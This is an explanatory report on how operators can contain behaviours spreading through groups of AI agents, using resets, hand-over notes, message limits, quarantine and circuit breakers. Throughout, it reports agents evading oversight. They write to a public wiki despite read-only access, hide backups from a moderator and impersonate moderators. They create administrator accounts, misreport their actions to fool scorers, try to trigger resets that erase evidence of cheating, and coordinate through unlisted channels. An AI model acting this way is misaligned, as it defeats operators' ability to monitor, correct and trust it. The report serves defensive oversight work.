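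The lightest form of context reset drops the most recent messages from an agent's context, so it continues from an earlier point. Suppose an agent reads a post about cheating at step 180 of a task and the operator notices at step 200. Cutting the context back to step 179 loses only 21 steps of work. But if a hint at step 90 had already started the behaviour, that hint stays in the context. Cutting the context also doesn't undo what the agent did. If the agent copied the post into a shared file at step 190, the copy is still there, and the agent no longer has a record of making it.

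Another option is compaction, which replaces most of the context with a summary and lets the same agent carry on. Software for long tasks often does this anyway, because a context can hold a limited amount of text. A good summary keeps the agent's goals, plans and useful discoveries, so it may also keep a way to cheat that looks like a useful discovery.

The operator can also end the session and start a new one with the original instructions and a hand-over note that records the work so far and the next steps. Apart from these, the new session keeps only what is in the agent's saved memory or a shared file.

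The most thorough reset clears the agents' contexts, saved memory and shared files. Agents then restart from their instructions alone, and finished work is kept only if the operator has checked it and stored it separately.

| Depth | What survives | Work lost | How the behaviour can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop recent messages | Earlier context, saved memory, shared files | The last few steps | It began before the cut |
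| Summarise and continue | The summary, saved memory, shared files | Details of earlier work | The summary keeps it as part of the plan |
| Fresh session with a note | The note, saved memory, shared files | Whatever the note leaves out | The note or a file passes it on |
| Wipe memory and shared files too | Instructions and weights | All unfinished work | The same model and task produce it again |

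An Anthropic engineering post on building software with long-running agents compares summaries with fresh sessions as ways to stop a model from ending its work early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do this as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Summarising did not solve the problem, but fresh sessions with a structured note did. The next model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, largely lacked this tendency, and the engineer stopped using the resets.

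The resets had therefore suppressed a habit in Sonnet 4.5 without removing it. The case is weaker evidence that summaries pass habits on, because the length of the session may have triggered the habit regardless of what the summary contained.

Fresh sessions also add overhead. Anthropic lists more complicated control software, delays and extra text for the model to process, but doesn't give separate figures for them. If a new session needs ten minutes to read its note and files, resetting every hour takes up 17 percent of the running time, and resetting every four hours takes up 4 percent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that measures like these can become outdated as models improve, so operators who reset on a schedule should check periodically whether the resets still help.

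### What a hand-over note passes on

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares agents to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. A handover note that tells the next agent too little leads to wasted work. For example, the article describes an agent that starts a new session, sees some progress and wrongly declares the whole project finished. A fuller note prevents this but is more likely to pass on an unwanted habit.

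Suppose two coding agents have started approving each other's changes without checking them, and one leaves this note for its next session: "Changes 1 to 6 approved. The reviewer is quick if you skip the work log. Next: change 7." The new session would learn the habit from the second sentence, which reads as a helpful tip. Deleting that sentence would not be enough, because the first still presents six unchecked changes as sound. A safer note would be "Changes 1 to 6 written, no test results on record. Next: change 7."

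Operators can make the note safer by giving it fixed fields, such as files changed, test results and remaining tasks, and filling in as many as possible from logs. Advice on how to do the work is the riskiest part. In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, a single sentence in an agent's saved plans shifted its prices.

Carrying over a command that has not yet run is also risky. When Wu and colleagues shortened the histories they inserted, one model did harm only where the history ended in a complete command. So a note should describe the state of the work and leave out any command the last session was about to run. New instructions alone may not help, since two of the models Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing an old goal when their history stayed in place.

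These experiments used complete histories or sentences written by researchers, so they don't show how often an agent's ordinary note about its own work passes on a habit. An operator can measure this by starting fresh sessions from the same point in the work, half with the agent's note and half with a note made only from logs, and comparing how often the behaviour appears in each group.

Someone other than the agent should also check the note. Anthropic found that agents asked to judge their own work confidently praised it even when it was mediocre. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the working agent self-critical, though the evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment. A checker built on the same model may still be too lenient, so it should compare the note with the logs rather than just judge whether it sounds reasonable.

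### Clearing agents together

A cleared agent can pick the behaviour up again from any agent that still has its old context. Suppose ten agents all show a behaviour and can all message each other. An operator clears them one at a time, 15 minutes apart, while the others keep working. In each 15-minute gap, a clean agent has a 2 percent chance of adopting the behaviour from each affected agent. (All these figures are invented.)

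After the first clearing, one clean agent is in contact with nine affected ones, which makes 9 risky pairs. After the second, two clean agents are in contact with eight affected ones, which makes 16. Adding up all nine gaps gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{9} i(10-i) = 165$$

risky pairs. The chance that none of them leads to adoption is $0.98^{165}$, or about 4 percent.

| How the operator clears ten agents | Risky pairs | Chance that at least one cleared agent adopts the behaviour again |
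|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with the others running | 165 | 96% |
| Two batches of five | 25 | 40% |
| All stopped, cleared, then restarted | 0 | 0% |
| The same, but one affected agent is missed and runs for nine more gaps | 81 | 81% |

The operator can clear the contexts one at a time, in any order, as long as all ten agents are stopped first and none restarts until the last one is clean. If one person does this at 15 minutes per agent, the group loses 25 agent-hours of work to idle time, compared with 2.5 when only one agent stops at a time. A script that clears them all in a minute would make this loss negligible.

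Clearing agents one at a time works much worse in larger groups. With $n$ agents there are $(n^3-n)/6$ risky pairs, so 20 agents produce 1,330, about eight times as many as ten.

A shared file can bring the behaviour back after a reset, just as a missed agent can. If each of the ten clean agents has a 20 percent chance of reading an old file and adopting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 89 percent. Long-lived posts are especially dangerous because they outlast any session.

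Deleting the file while agents are running can fail too, as Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts from OpenAI's July message board. When one team's file disappeared from the shared store and the agent responsible for it did not respond, a teammate with its own copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and put the file back. Other agents ran scripts that checked for a file and restored it if it was missing. They wanted these scripts to keep working even if the agents crashed. An operator therefore has to stop background programs as well as agents before deleting anything.

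Clearing all the agents at the same time matters less if fresh agents rarely adopt the behaviour, as in Cahyono's code-review game after the reward was turned off. Before stopping a large and useful group, an operator could add a few fresh agents to it and see how many adopt the behaviour. But if the behaviour is dangerous, stopping all the agents first is safer than waiting for the result.

### When a behaviour returns after a wipe

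Behaviour can return even after a complete wipe. Cahyono's pairs of DeepSeek agents went back to approving each other after one, but they were still being rewarded for it. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 show more clearly that behaviour can recur from unchanged weights, because there was no reward to bring it back.

In the system card for Opus 4, the safety assessment published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic described connecting two copies of the model and letting them talk without a set task. By 30 turns, according to the card as quoted by IFLScience, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with spiritual exchanges, Sanskrit or silence in the form of blank space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The company had not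 intentionally trained the model to do this.

The drift also appeared in automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role. About 13 percent of these interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, according to the card, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* Having a task probably made the drift less common, although the tests also differed from the open conversations in other ways.

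If the behaviour appears in 13 percent of sessions, ten fresh sessions in a row would all look normal about 25 percent of the time, so a short run of normal sessions doesn't show that a reset has worked.

Later models seem to settle on different subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of newer tests by Anthropic, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Each conversation began with some version of an instruction to act freely.

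| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity (roughly, whether their words were sincere or a performance) | About 46% |

The table counts topics, and a conversation about consciousness need not become spiritual, so it doesn't measure how often the original behaviour occurs in newer models. But the most common topic changed with the model while the set-up stayed the same, which is good evidence that the topic came from the weights.

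Since the drift takes many turns, an operator could often prevent it by ending conversations early. But the operator would have to keep doing this for as long as the model was in use. Giving the agents a task, changing how they interact or retraining the model would address the cause more directly.

### DSEWiki

In May and June 2026, by contrast, the owner of a small public website could delete the shared files but had no control over the agents writing them. The site, DSEWiki, was a German programming wiki about 25 years old that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) traced about 18,000 posts to agents that used DSEWiki and related sites to communicate. Many of the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.

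The agents had timed research tasks, usually with five questions. They could spend a long time on the first question but had as little as about a minute for each later one, so an answer another agent had already posted was very useful. Their environment let them read websites but not write to them, but they found a way around this and first posted on DSEWiki on 24 May. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026).

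A moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that he spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. Over five days in June he removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, so the board kept growing.

Agents also adapted to the deletions. On 19 June, one noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order. It created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach it last, and told other agents where to find it. Some agents impersonated the site's moderators. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that agents replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time. None of this required agents to remember the board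 between sessions, because running agents could repost their findings and new ones could read whatever the moderator had not yet deleted.

The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. The moderator's clean-up took another five weeks. Hundreds of pages were still online when the edits stopped, so deletion clearly did not end the activity, but it is less certain what did.

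| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents made backups and kept posting after deletions | The wiki's public edit history records it |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI acknowledged the incident after the report appeared |
| OpenAI stopped the agents on 22 June | Von Arx and colleagues infer this from visits by OpenAI-related internet addresses the day before |
| They were a different group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face | Von Arx and colleagues think this is probable, and OpenAI says the two incidents were separate |
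| Training had taught the model about the wiki | An unconfirmed suggestion |

Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. The timing makes the inference about 22 June plausible, but the agents' tasks might also have ended that day. Von Arx and colleagues had only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, and don't know whether the agents were being trained or tested.

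*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may explain why so many separate agents found the same forgotten wiki. If training rewarded agents that used the site, knowledge of it could have entered the weights, and new agents would look there even after the moderator had deleted every page. The agents might instead have found it independently while searching for somewhere to write.

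Agents on OpenAI's July board began their messages with "zz". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thinks the wiki explains this, which would suggest that something carried over. Wijk and colleagues had already offered a simpler explanation. The tool agents used to read the board listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages appeared first. On the wiki, the prefix served to delay deletion. Agents could easily have found the two uses separately.

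Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also made nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a school teacher and posted more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding more. Clearing public sites one by one therefore needs the cooperation of many strangers, while the company running the agents can end their sessions itself.

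### Copying the evidence first

Researchers could reconstruct the events on DSEWiki because its software saved earlier versions of most pages. Von Arx and colleagues used this history to rebuild all but a few of the deleted pages. OpenAI's first message board was accidentally wiped. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the wipe and could not study how the board had developed.

Storage space is rarely a good reason not to keep a copy: Willison fitted the wiki data into a 68-megabyte database. The behaviour can spread during copying, so the safest order is to stop the agents, copy everything, clear the originals and then restart the agents.

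The copy should include each agent's context and saved memory, the shared files with their earlier versions, the instructions, and a record of which model each agent ran on. It should also include the exact time of every action. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened before they could work out which agents had copied which others.

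Operators also need to make the copy before agents can alter the originals. OpenAI copied the July board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the service. Wijk and colleagues thought tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. They also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined misreported some of the agent's actions, because agents had been testing ways to fool the program that scored them. All the cases they found were small tests. Agents would find it harder to falsify logs that the surrounding system records outside their reach.

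Resets can leave gaps in the record of an agent's activity. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of that activity, partly because containers had reset during the runs. Some agents tried to trigger a reset because it would have erased signs of cheating from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July. If a reset can erase the only record of what an agent did, the agent may have a reason to trigger one, and the operator should save a copy elsewhere before any reset.

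Explaining a behaviour sometimes takes more than saved text. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, and to have complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing it. An operator also needs the old histories to test whether an earlier checkpoint would have behaved the same way.

The copy can spread the behaviour again if agents read it, so the operator should keep it where no agent has access. It may also contain working passwords, as the July board did, and the operator should revoke any it finds.

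## Limiting messages between agents

Clearing removes what agents have written, but they can write it again. Communication limits reduce what agents read from one another afterwards. Operators can apply these limits while the group keeps working, but every limit also delays some useful messages.

Most message limits lower the number of contacts per hour ($c$) in the spread formula $R = cpD$, but a limit can also lower the chance that a contact leads to adoption ($p$) or the number of hours a source stays readable ($D$).

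| Limit | Effect on the formula | Useful work it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per hour | Lowers $c$ | Quick exchanges, such as two agents fixing a bug together |
| Number of contacts | Lowers $c$ | Finding an agent that knows the answer |
| Who may write to whom | Lowers $c$ to zero for some pairs | Work that crosses team boundaries |
| Length or format | Lowers $p$ | Sharing logs, code and other evidence |
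| Delay | No change to $R$, but the spread takes longer | Work that needs many replies |
| Review before delivery | Lowers $c$ by stopping some messages | Everything, while messages wait for the reviewer |

### How far each limit goes

In the earlier example, an affected agent contacts four others an hour for two hours and 40 percent of contacts lead to adoption, so $R$ is 3.2. To bring $R$ below 1, the operator has to keep contacts below $1/(pD)$, or 1.25 an hour. If each message reached one agent, a cap of one message an hour would work but a cap of two would not. But two agents fixing a bug may need dozens of messages an hour.

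A cap on the number of partners suits such a pair better, because they can still message each other as often as they like. If each agent has three partners and picked up the behaviour from one of them, it can pass it on to at most two. With a 40 percent chance that each of those two adopts it, $R$ is 0.8. But repeated messages can raise $R$. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which planted errors in teams of agents, models each exposure as another chance of adoption. Three exposures at 40 percent each give a 78 percent chance of adoption, which raises $R$ to about 1.6. A cap on partners may therefore need a cap on messages as well.

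Operators can also restrict which agents can message each other. In a chain, each agent hands its work only to the next. *From Spark to Fire* found that a planted error then advanced step by step, which gives the operator time to notice it but doesn't stop it. Operators can instead route every message through a coordinator. If each of ten workers has the same 40 percent chance of picking up the behaviour from an affected coordinator, four of them will do so on average. The behaviour therefore keeps growing unless fewer than one in four affected workers passes it to the coordinator, so the coordinator has to be much harder to influence than the workers.

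Limits on message length or format leave agents less room to argue for a plan. As with hand-over notes, an operator could allow only fixed fields and ban ready-to-run commands. Agents can still get around these limits with a very short message that names a file containing the full plan.

A channel can also be too narrow. In Cahyono's code-review game, agents that couldn't send their work logs settled into approving code without them. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that tight budgets for text and turns during training also reward efficient messages, which people may find harder to read and monitor.

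Holding every message for an hour leaves $R$ at 3.2, provided the recipients are still running when the message arrives. The number of affected agents would double about every 86 minutes instead of every 38. A task that needs ten exchanges would take ten hours longer.

A delay is mainly useful for giving someone time to check the messages. If a reviewer stops a share $v$ of the messages that carry the behaviour, $R$ becomes $(1-v)cpD$. To bring $R$ below 1 in this example, the reviewer has to stop more than 69 percent of them. For the post that stays readable for 48 hours, which has an $R$ of 76.8, the reviewer has to stop more than 98.7 percent.

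People can't review the messages in a busy group of agents without help. At 30 seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's July board would have taken about 580 hours to read. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes software that checks exchanges between agents or looks for suspicious patterns of contact over time. It treats running these checks at scale without slowing collaboration as an open problem. Anderson adds that if the forbidden behaviour still earns reward in training, models may learn to hide it better from an automated checker.

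### Favours without a shared channel

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests what happens when agents lose a shared channel. Its benchmark, FavorBench, gives two agents separate tasks in one code repository. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that belongs to the other, the owner. The requester can't edit the file and has to send the change to a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding for the remaining ten.

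The owner can edit the file without breaking any access restriction, but nobody tells it to help and it gains nothing by helping. The researchers count it as a favour when the owner makes an unreviewed change that is outside its own task but necessary for the requester's.

Five of the ten tasks contain a trap, where the obvious change would break a service that belongs to a third team with no agent in the conversation. A safe alternative always exists. The harm rate is the share of favours on these tasks that break the third team's service.

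Normally, both agents can read everything in the shared channel, including requests addressed to the reviewer. In one condition, the researchers replaced the channel with direct messages, so only the requester and the reviewer could see review requests. In two others, they kept the channel but added an instruction. They ran each condition 20 times with GPT-6-Luna.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harm rate | Tasks the requester completed |
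|---|---|---|---|
| Shared channel | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Instruction to send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| No shared channel | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Instruction to do only one's own task | 0% | No favours | 0% |

With the shared channel, about 60 percent of favours were voluntary, meaning that the owner saw a request meant for the reviewer and dealt with it. Removing the channel ended these favours, and every remaining favour followed a direct request to the owner. When told to ask only the reviewer, requesters stopped asking owners directly, but owners still read the requests in the channel and acted on many of them.

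Harm continued after the channel was removed because it depended on how the owner made the change, while the channel affected whether the owner learned that the requester needed something. Neither agent was told that the third team relied on the file, and removing messages could not give them that information. The tests they could run still passed after a harmful change.

The 33 percent is a share of a much smaller number of favours. Harmful favours fell from about 38 to 7 per 100 trap tasks, if favours were equally common on tasks with and without traps. The change in the harm rate is uncertain because the 33 percent is based on roughly 20 favours, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 55 percent.

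Giving agents more information reduced the harm rate. In a separate comparison using only trap tasks, Choudhury and colleagues told agents about failures in other teams' services before the next task. The harm rate fell from 43.9 to 25.5 percent, and to 20.7 percent when the report also identified the exact change that caused the failure. Favours became slightly more common.

In a smaller test of ten runs in which the reviewer kept working, favours fell from 54 percent of tasks to none, and requesters completed 93 percent of their tasks instead of 54 percent. This may be the most useful result for an operator. Before restricting messages, an operator should therefore check whether agents are using them to get around an official route that has stopped working.

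These restrictions were all tested on one model. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours almost never harmed the third team, so the harm rate also depends heavily on the model.

### The cost to the group's work

Cutting messages between agents can make the group perform worse, and the size of the effect depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The table shows how three kinds of team performed relative to a single agent on four of those benchmarks.

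| Task | No messages between agents | Free discussion | Messages through a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On all four, teams that couldn't exchange messages did worst. But on a benchmark of command-line tasks, teams without messages did 2 percent better than a single agent, while those with a coordinator did 19 percent worse.

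Financial analysis splits into parts, so agents could research different sources and combine what they found. But crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps. In one example, a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object, although a single agent needed only three turns for the whole job.

Kim and colleagues also estimated from transcripts how much extra work coordination failures caused, giving a factor of 17.2 for teams without messages and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. The effect on failed tasks was much smaller, with error rates only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single-agent rate. Agents that never communicate can't pass errors to one another, but in those teams the software joined the agents' answers together without comparing them, whereas a coordinator could catch a mistake before it reached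 the final result. An operator who cuts messages between agents should therefore keep some check on their combined output.

Sometimes the operator can use a single agent instead of a group, which avoids the need to limit messages. When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks, adding agents tended to lower performance.

Making agents more suspicious has a similar drawback. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction that could lead to an explosion. They left the message channels open and tried to lower $p$ by giving some agents a general safety instruction and others a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. The passive version of each told the agent to refuse malicious instructions or showed it having refused one. In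 the active version, the agent also worked to stop them from spreading.

The laboratory avoided the explosion in 76.7 percent of simulations without a defence and in 83.3 to 90 percent with the defences. Active false memories worked best. The researchers then gave agents harmless but unusual instructions in 5,400 separate trials. For some models, the defences that made agents safest also made them more likely to refuse these instructions.

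The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but the testing method is still useful. Measuring only the malicious messages would have missed the downside, and the same is true when testing a message limit. Each trial of a limit should count the useful tasks that agents fail to finish as well as the cases of spread.

### Channels nobody listed

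A limit covers only the channels the operator knows about. Wu and colleagues looked for other channels in 14 deployment cases, drawn from 15 public code repositories for running and testing agents. They read the default settings and published configurations and ran five small tests. The table gives six of their findings.

| Set-up | What separate runs shared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with Docker | A default network | Data passed between containers |
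| Harbor with Docker | No common network | The attempted transfer failed |
| Docker templates in Inspect | No network | Networking is off in the published settings |
| WebArena through BrowserGym | Accounts and application data | A possible channel, identified from the code |
| Scoring for SWE-bench Pro | A workspace for repeated attempts at a task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| Retail tasks in τ-bench | No task data | Each trial loaded its own copy |

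In the first case, the researchers started two containers in the usual way, with no shared folder. They placed three new markers in one container and read all three from the other. When they set the receiving container's network to "none", the transfer failed, but commands inside the container still worked. That setting also blocks websites and software downloads, so it suits only tasks that can run without them.

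The test involved no AI model, and the researchers supplied the address of the first container, so it shows that a path existed but not whether agents would find it or act on what they read there. An operator can run the same kind of check by placing a new marker in one run and looking for it in another. Wu and colleagues recommend checking later runs too, because a saved object can connect agents that never ran at the same time.

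Limiting the official channel can move messages to one of these places, because the agents still have the same reason to communicate. OpenAI's agents improvised channels in training when their official collaboration tool was switched off, and DSEWiki was another case. Anderson describes a third case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated across separate evaluation runs through public code repositories. Some used accounts that other agents had created.

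These cases show that agents can find unlisted channels, but none includes a comparison of the same group before and after a limit. In the nearest comparison, Choudhury and colleagues removed the shared channel, and requesters asked owners directly no more often than before (38 percent of tasks, compared with 42.5 percent). Displacement is therefore a risk, but probably not a result of every limit.

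Even a little displacement can matter if the new channel keeps messages for longer. When agents use several channels, their contributions add up:

$$R = \sum_k c_k\,p_k\,D_k$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cap on the official channel reduces $R$, the average number of agents to which each affected agent spreads the behaviour, from 3.2 to 0.8, and one affected agent in 20 responds by leaving a post in an unlisted folder. If one agent reads the post every four hours for 48 hours, and 40 percent of readers adopt the behaviour, each post leads to 4.8 further cases. Averaged over all affected agents, that adds 0.24 and brings $R$ to 1.04, so the behaviour spreads again, with little sign of it on the official channel.

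After introducing a limit, the operator should therefore watch every place where agents can write. If agents send fewer official messages and new files start appearing elsewhere, they may have moved their communication to those files. Agents on the July board mostly discussed tasks they could not solve, so an official way to report an impossible task might remove one reason to look for another channel.

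### What a rate limit cannot do

A rate limit caps how many messages an agent can send, but many agents can read a single message. If 50 agents open the same post and 40 percent adopt the behaviour it describes, the behaviour has spread to 20 agents from one message. To slow this, the operator has to delete the post or restrict who can read it.

A group can also remain very active while each agent stays under its own cap. With a cap of one message an hour per agent, the 1,200 agents on the July board could still have posted 28,800 messages a day and reached 70,000 in under two and a half days. The cap would have had more effect in the main board's first three hours, when it would have allowed at most 159 messages instead of 1,188. A cap on the whole board would limit the total, but a few busy agents could use up the allowance and prevent the others from posting.

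Agents can also fit more into each action. Choudhury and colleagues limited the owner's turns. A turn is a single response from the model and can include several actions. Cutting the limit from 15 turns to 8 halved favours, from 86 to 43 percent of tasks. With four turns, favours stopped, and owners still completed 98 percent of their own tasks. But when the researchers also told owners to help, favours rose to 87 percent under the same limit. Owners had had enough turns to help but had put their own work first. A similar cap might do little to limit messages between agents that have a strong reason to communicate.

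Finally, a limit that slows spread does not stop it if $R$ stays above 1. In *Agent Smith* (2024), an early simulation that Wu and colleagues describe, a harmful image placed in one agent's memory spread through a population whose agents met in pairs. Even with each agent meeting only one partner at a time, if every meeting passed the image on, the number of affected agents would double each round and exceed a million after 20 rounds.

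When adoption is less certain, a cap can at least slow the spread. In the running example, halving contacts from four to two an hour lowers $R$ from 3.2 to 1.6. The behaviour would then take nearly 21 hours to spread from one agent to 500, instead of about six. The extra 15 hours help if someone uses them to find the source or stop the group, but are of little use if the cap makes everyone think the problem is over.

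The timing of a limit matters too, because later messages may not undo what earlier ones established. *Position* (2026), a paper on how patterns of contact affect groups of agents, reports that large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. If this holds in other groups, a cap introduced after capable agents have agreed on a plan will mostly block the few messages that might have led them to revise it. Operators should set the limits before the run starts and exempt corrections from people or trusted checkers.

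## Isolating agents and stopping groups automatically

A message limit leaves affected agents running, so a behaviour can keep spreading despite the limit. Quarantine removes particular agents from the group. A circuit breaker can stop the whole group before anyone has read an alert, but it will sometimes stop groups that had no problem.

### Quarantining one agent

Suppose one of 50 coding agents has posted instructions for fooling the program that scores their work. The operator first has to find out which agent wrote the post. The name on it may not be enough, because agents can share accounts or impersonate others, so the operator matches the post to a session using logs that the agents can't edit. The same logs should show which agents opened the post.

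The operator then blocks the agent from sending messages and writing to shared files, since this is how the behaviour reaches other agents. Next, the operator blocks incoming messages so that other agents can't send it new plans. The operator also has to remove the agent's tools, because the agent could leave a message anywhere those tools can write.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop held in May 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency. Participants warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that uses several tools and connected services. The operator should therefore revoke every password and access key the agent holds. The operator can still miss some, because agents may have created their own. On 20 July, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

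Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has started. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that the agent may already have delegated a task, scheduled one for later or launched a program that runs by itself. A program could also begin a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the operator would have to disable that task before stopping the agent. Lu recommends keeping a protected record of everything each agent starts. A separate checker should then look for running programs, pending tasks and access that still works. If the activity is dangerous, the operator must stop the agent without waiting for this check.

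The operator keeps a copy of the agent's state and gives its unfinished task to another agent. The replacement should start from checked work, because it could pick up the behaviour from the old agent's history. The operator also needs to check that the task is possible, because otherwise the replacement will have the same reason to cheat.

### Silence or a cautious role

An operator may prefer to keep using an agent that is only suspected of causing problems. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested two milder measures in *Before Agents Speak* (2026), using small teams of agents that answered questions in medicine, mathematics and general knowledge. Before the agents exchanged any messages, a program estimated how likely each one was to give a false answer, based on its role description, the question and the pattern of connections in the team.

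The researchers then either silenced the riskiest agent or gave it a more cautious role. A silenced agent could still receive messages but not send them. Teams with a silenced agent answered 63.6 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.6 percent for teams with a cautious one. The cautious role did better in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Lin and colleagues suggest that silencing an agent may also remove useful information.

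Another possible explanation is that the new role may have removed the cause of the errors, since the researchers had deliberately given some agents vague or misleading roles. A habit picked up from other agents is harder to correct with a new role because it is also in the agent's history. The experiment also used older models and looked only at wrong answers. A cautious role is reasonable for an agent that seems likely to make mistakes, but an agent already spreading harmful instructions should lose its ability to write.

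### When contacts are already affected

Quarantine does not help agents that have already read the post. In the earlier example, an affected agent contacts four others an hour and 40 percent of them adopt the behaviour. If the operator isolates every affected agent one hour after it adopts the behaviour, each has already passed it to an average of 1.6 others. The number of affected agents therefore keeps growing, even though the operator eventually isolates every one. To stop the growth, the operator would have to isolate each agent within about 37 minutes of its adopting the behaviour.

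Isolating the agent's direct contacts as well is better but may still not be enough, because those contacts have had time to pass the behaviour on. If all sessions are still running after $t$ hours, the average number of affected agents is

$$N(t) = e^{cpt}$$

After one hour this is $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. That total includes the first agent, an average of 1.6 agents it contacted directly, and about 2.4 it never contacted. An operator who isolates only the first agent and its direct contacts leaves the other 2.4 free to continue.

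Predicting which agents will cause trouble doesn't solve this either. Of the agents that went on to give false answers, only 41.4 percent were the ones Lin and colleagues had ranked as riskiest. The top three ranks included 76.2 percent of them, but isolating three agents would remove nearly half of a seven-agent team.

If the logs show every contact, the operator can follow the whole chain. Otherwise, it is safer to isolate every agent with access to the same shared store until someone has worked out which agents read what. The operator should also block messages within the isolated group, or its members can continue to influence one another. Isolation delays many unaffected agents. In the example, on average 2.4 of the four agents contacted each hour didn't adopt the behaviour.

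### The parts of a circuit breaker

Following a chain of contacts takes time, during which the behaviour may keep spreading. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A circuit breaker acts on a measurement without waiting for a person.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for economies in which AI agents trade with one another. The breakers would respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The mildest response would be to raise transaction costs or slow down particular agents, and the strongest would be to pause all non-essential activity.

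An operator designing a circuit breaker has five decisions to make. The table uses an invented rule for the group of 50 coding agents.

| Part | What the operator decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What to measure | How many agents have written outside their own folders in the past three hours |
| Threshold | What level triggers a stop | Five agents |
| Scope | Who has to stop | Every agent that can read the files involved |
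| Length of stop | When the stop can end | After a person has reviewed it, with no automatic expiry |
| Restart rule | What has to happen first | Someone finds the cause, checks the files and gets a named manager's approval |

A low threshold stops a group sooner but also interrupts more ordinary work. On OpenAI's July board, the number of agents posting doubled about every 31 minutes at first. At that rate, a behaviour that starts with one agent reaches five agents after 72 minutes and 50 after nearly three hours.

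The operator must also decide what happens if the monitoring signal disappears. On 16 October 2026, NIST published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance recommends shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. Without such a policy, agents could avoid a stop by disabling the monitor.

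Researchers testing a model in a sealed environment may reasonably set a higher threshold for stopping a run. Lu notes that if an agent escapes an inner barrier while an outer one still holds, researchers may want to see whether it recruits other agents. They should still stop the run if it could affect real systems or people, goes beyond the agreed limits, or becomes too hard to monitor.

Deciding how much to stop depends on good records. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend an entire system unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an incident reaches. Likewise, an automatic rule can't stop only the affected work without a record of which agents started it.

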